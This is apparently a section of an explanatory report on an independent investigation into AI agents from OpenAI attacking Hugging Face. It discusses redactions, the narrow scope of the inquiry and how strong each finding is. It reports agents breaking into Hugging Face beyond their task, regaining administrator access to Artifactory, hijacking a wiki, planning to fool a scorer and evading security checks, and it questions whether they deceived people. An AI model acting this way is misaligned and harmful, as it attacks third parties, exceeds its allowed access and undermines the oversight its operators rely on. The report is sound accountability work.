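OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The agreed questions also excluded how much damage the agents had done, how well OpenAI had responded, and whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face.

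OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to print only 30, to protect its intellectual property, and they had to paraphrase the rest. Readers therefore can't judge what an agent meant in those passages, although the investigators mark the places where they were unsure. OpenAI also removed figures such as how many agents it had launched and how often resets happened. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

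The exact instructions the agents received are also missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's technical report does not include them, nor any code or real messages from the board. The investigators describe the instructions but do not print them. The wording might help explain why the agents were so sure that a judge would read their transcripts.

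Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, rejects intellectual property as a reason for the restrictions. She argues that inspectors get access to nuclear systems and aircraft even though the companies behind them also care about their intellectual property. Other critics object to calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and can decide whether to invite the same people again.

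The investigators acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. But they stand by their claims, and they praise the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way.

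OpenAI clearly did not use its power to suppress the main story, much of which is embarrassing to it. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found OpenAI's own report disappointing and the outsiders' far more revealing. The limits on dates and questions are probably more serious than the redactions, because investigators can argue for publishing an important finding only if the agreement let them look for it.

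### Nobody outside has checked the following week

No outside investigators appear to have published an examination of the board or OpenAI's servers after 13 July. OpenAI covers the attacks on its infrastructure in a separate part of its technical report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their analysis shows that agents had regained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July. But only OpenAI has reported that agents controlled the machines running Artifactory by 19 July, and most of what is known about the boards of May and June also comes from OpenAI alone.

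Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. EU law gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

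### Which findings are solid

The most reliable findings are confirmed by a second source or appear directly in the agents' own words. Findings about motives and achievements depend more on Sol's interpretation. The least reliable are claims that something rarely or never happened, because Sol's searches missed things the investigators later found.

| Finding | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
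| About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Strong | The entries survive, and the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample |
| Agents could calculate the correct flags | Strong | One agent compared a calculated flag with the real one from its target |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong | Both companies found evidence of it in their own systems |
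| Many agents knew the attack was outside their task | Strong, but the share is unknown | They wrote this plainly, though the check covered few transcripts |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Plausible | The number comes from Sol, and searching for exposed credentials was enough to count |
| The attackers mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Plausible | They already had the flags, but nobody checked Sol's labels in detail |
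| The group did things a single agent could not | Plausible | The trip-wires are a convincing case, but there is no comparison for most of the others |
| No agent changed earlier entries in its real transcript by 13 July | Plausible | The search found no successes or near-successes, but a success could be invisible |
| Agents had administrator control of the machines running Artifactory by 19 July | Plausible | Only OpenAI has described this, though it had little reason to invent it |
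| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Weak | The finding depends on a kind of judgement that Sol is known to get wrong |
| Agents did not take advantage of one another's work | Weak | None of the twelve searches looked for this |

The rating for deception is the most debatable. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression as the investigators, and the company's unfinished search for severe deception had found nothing notable. The agents' explicit plans to fool the scorer also show that they did not always hide such intentions in their reasoning.

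On the other hand, Sol reported that agents very often thought about how to get past automated security checks. It is not always clear whether an agent meant to deceive a check or the people who rely on it. An agent that gives a malicious change a harmless description may be trying to fool a scanner, a Hugging Face employee, or both. To find out, people would have to read a random sample of such cases in full, without relying on Sol to choose or explain them.
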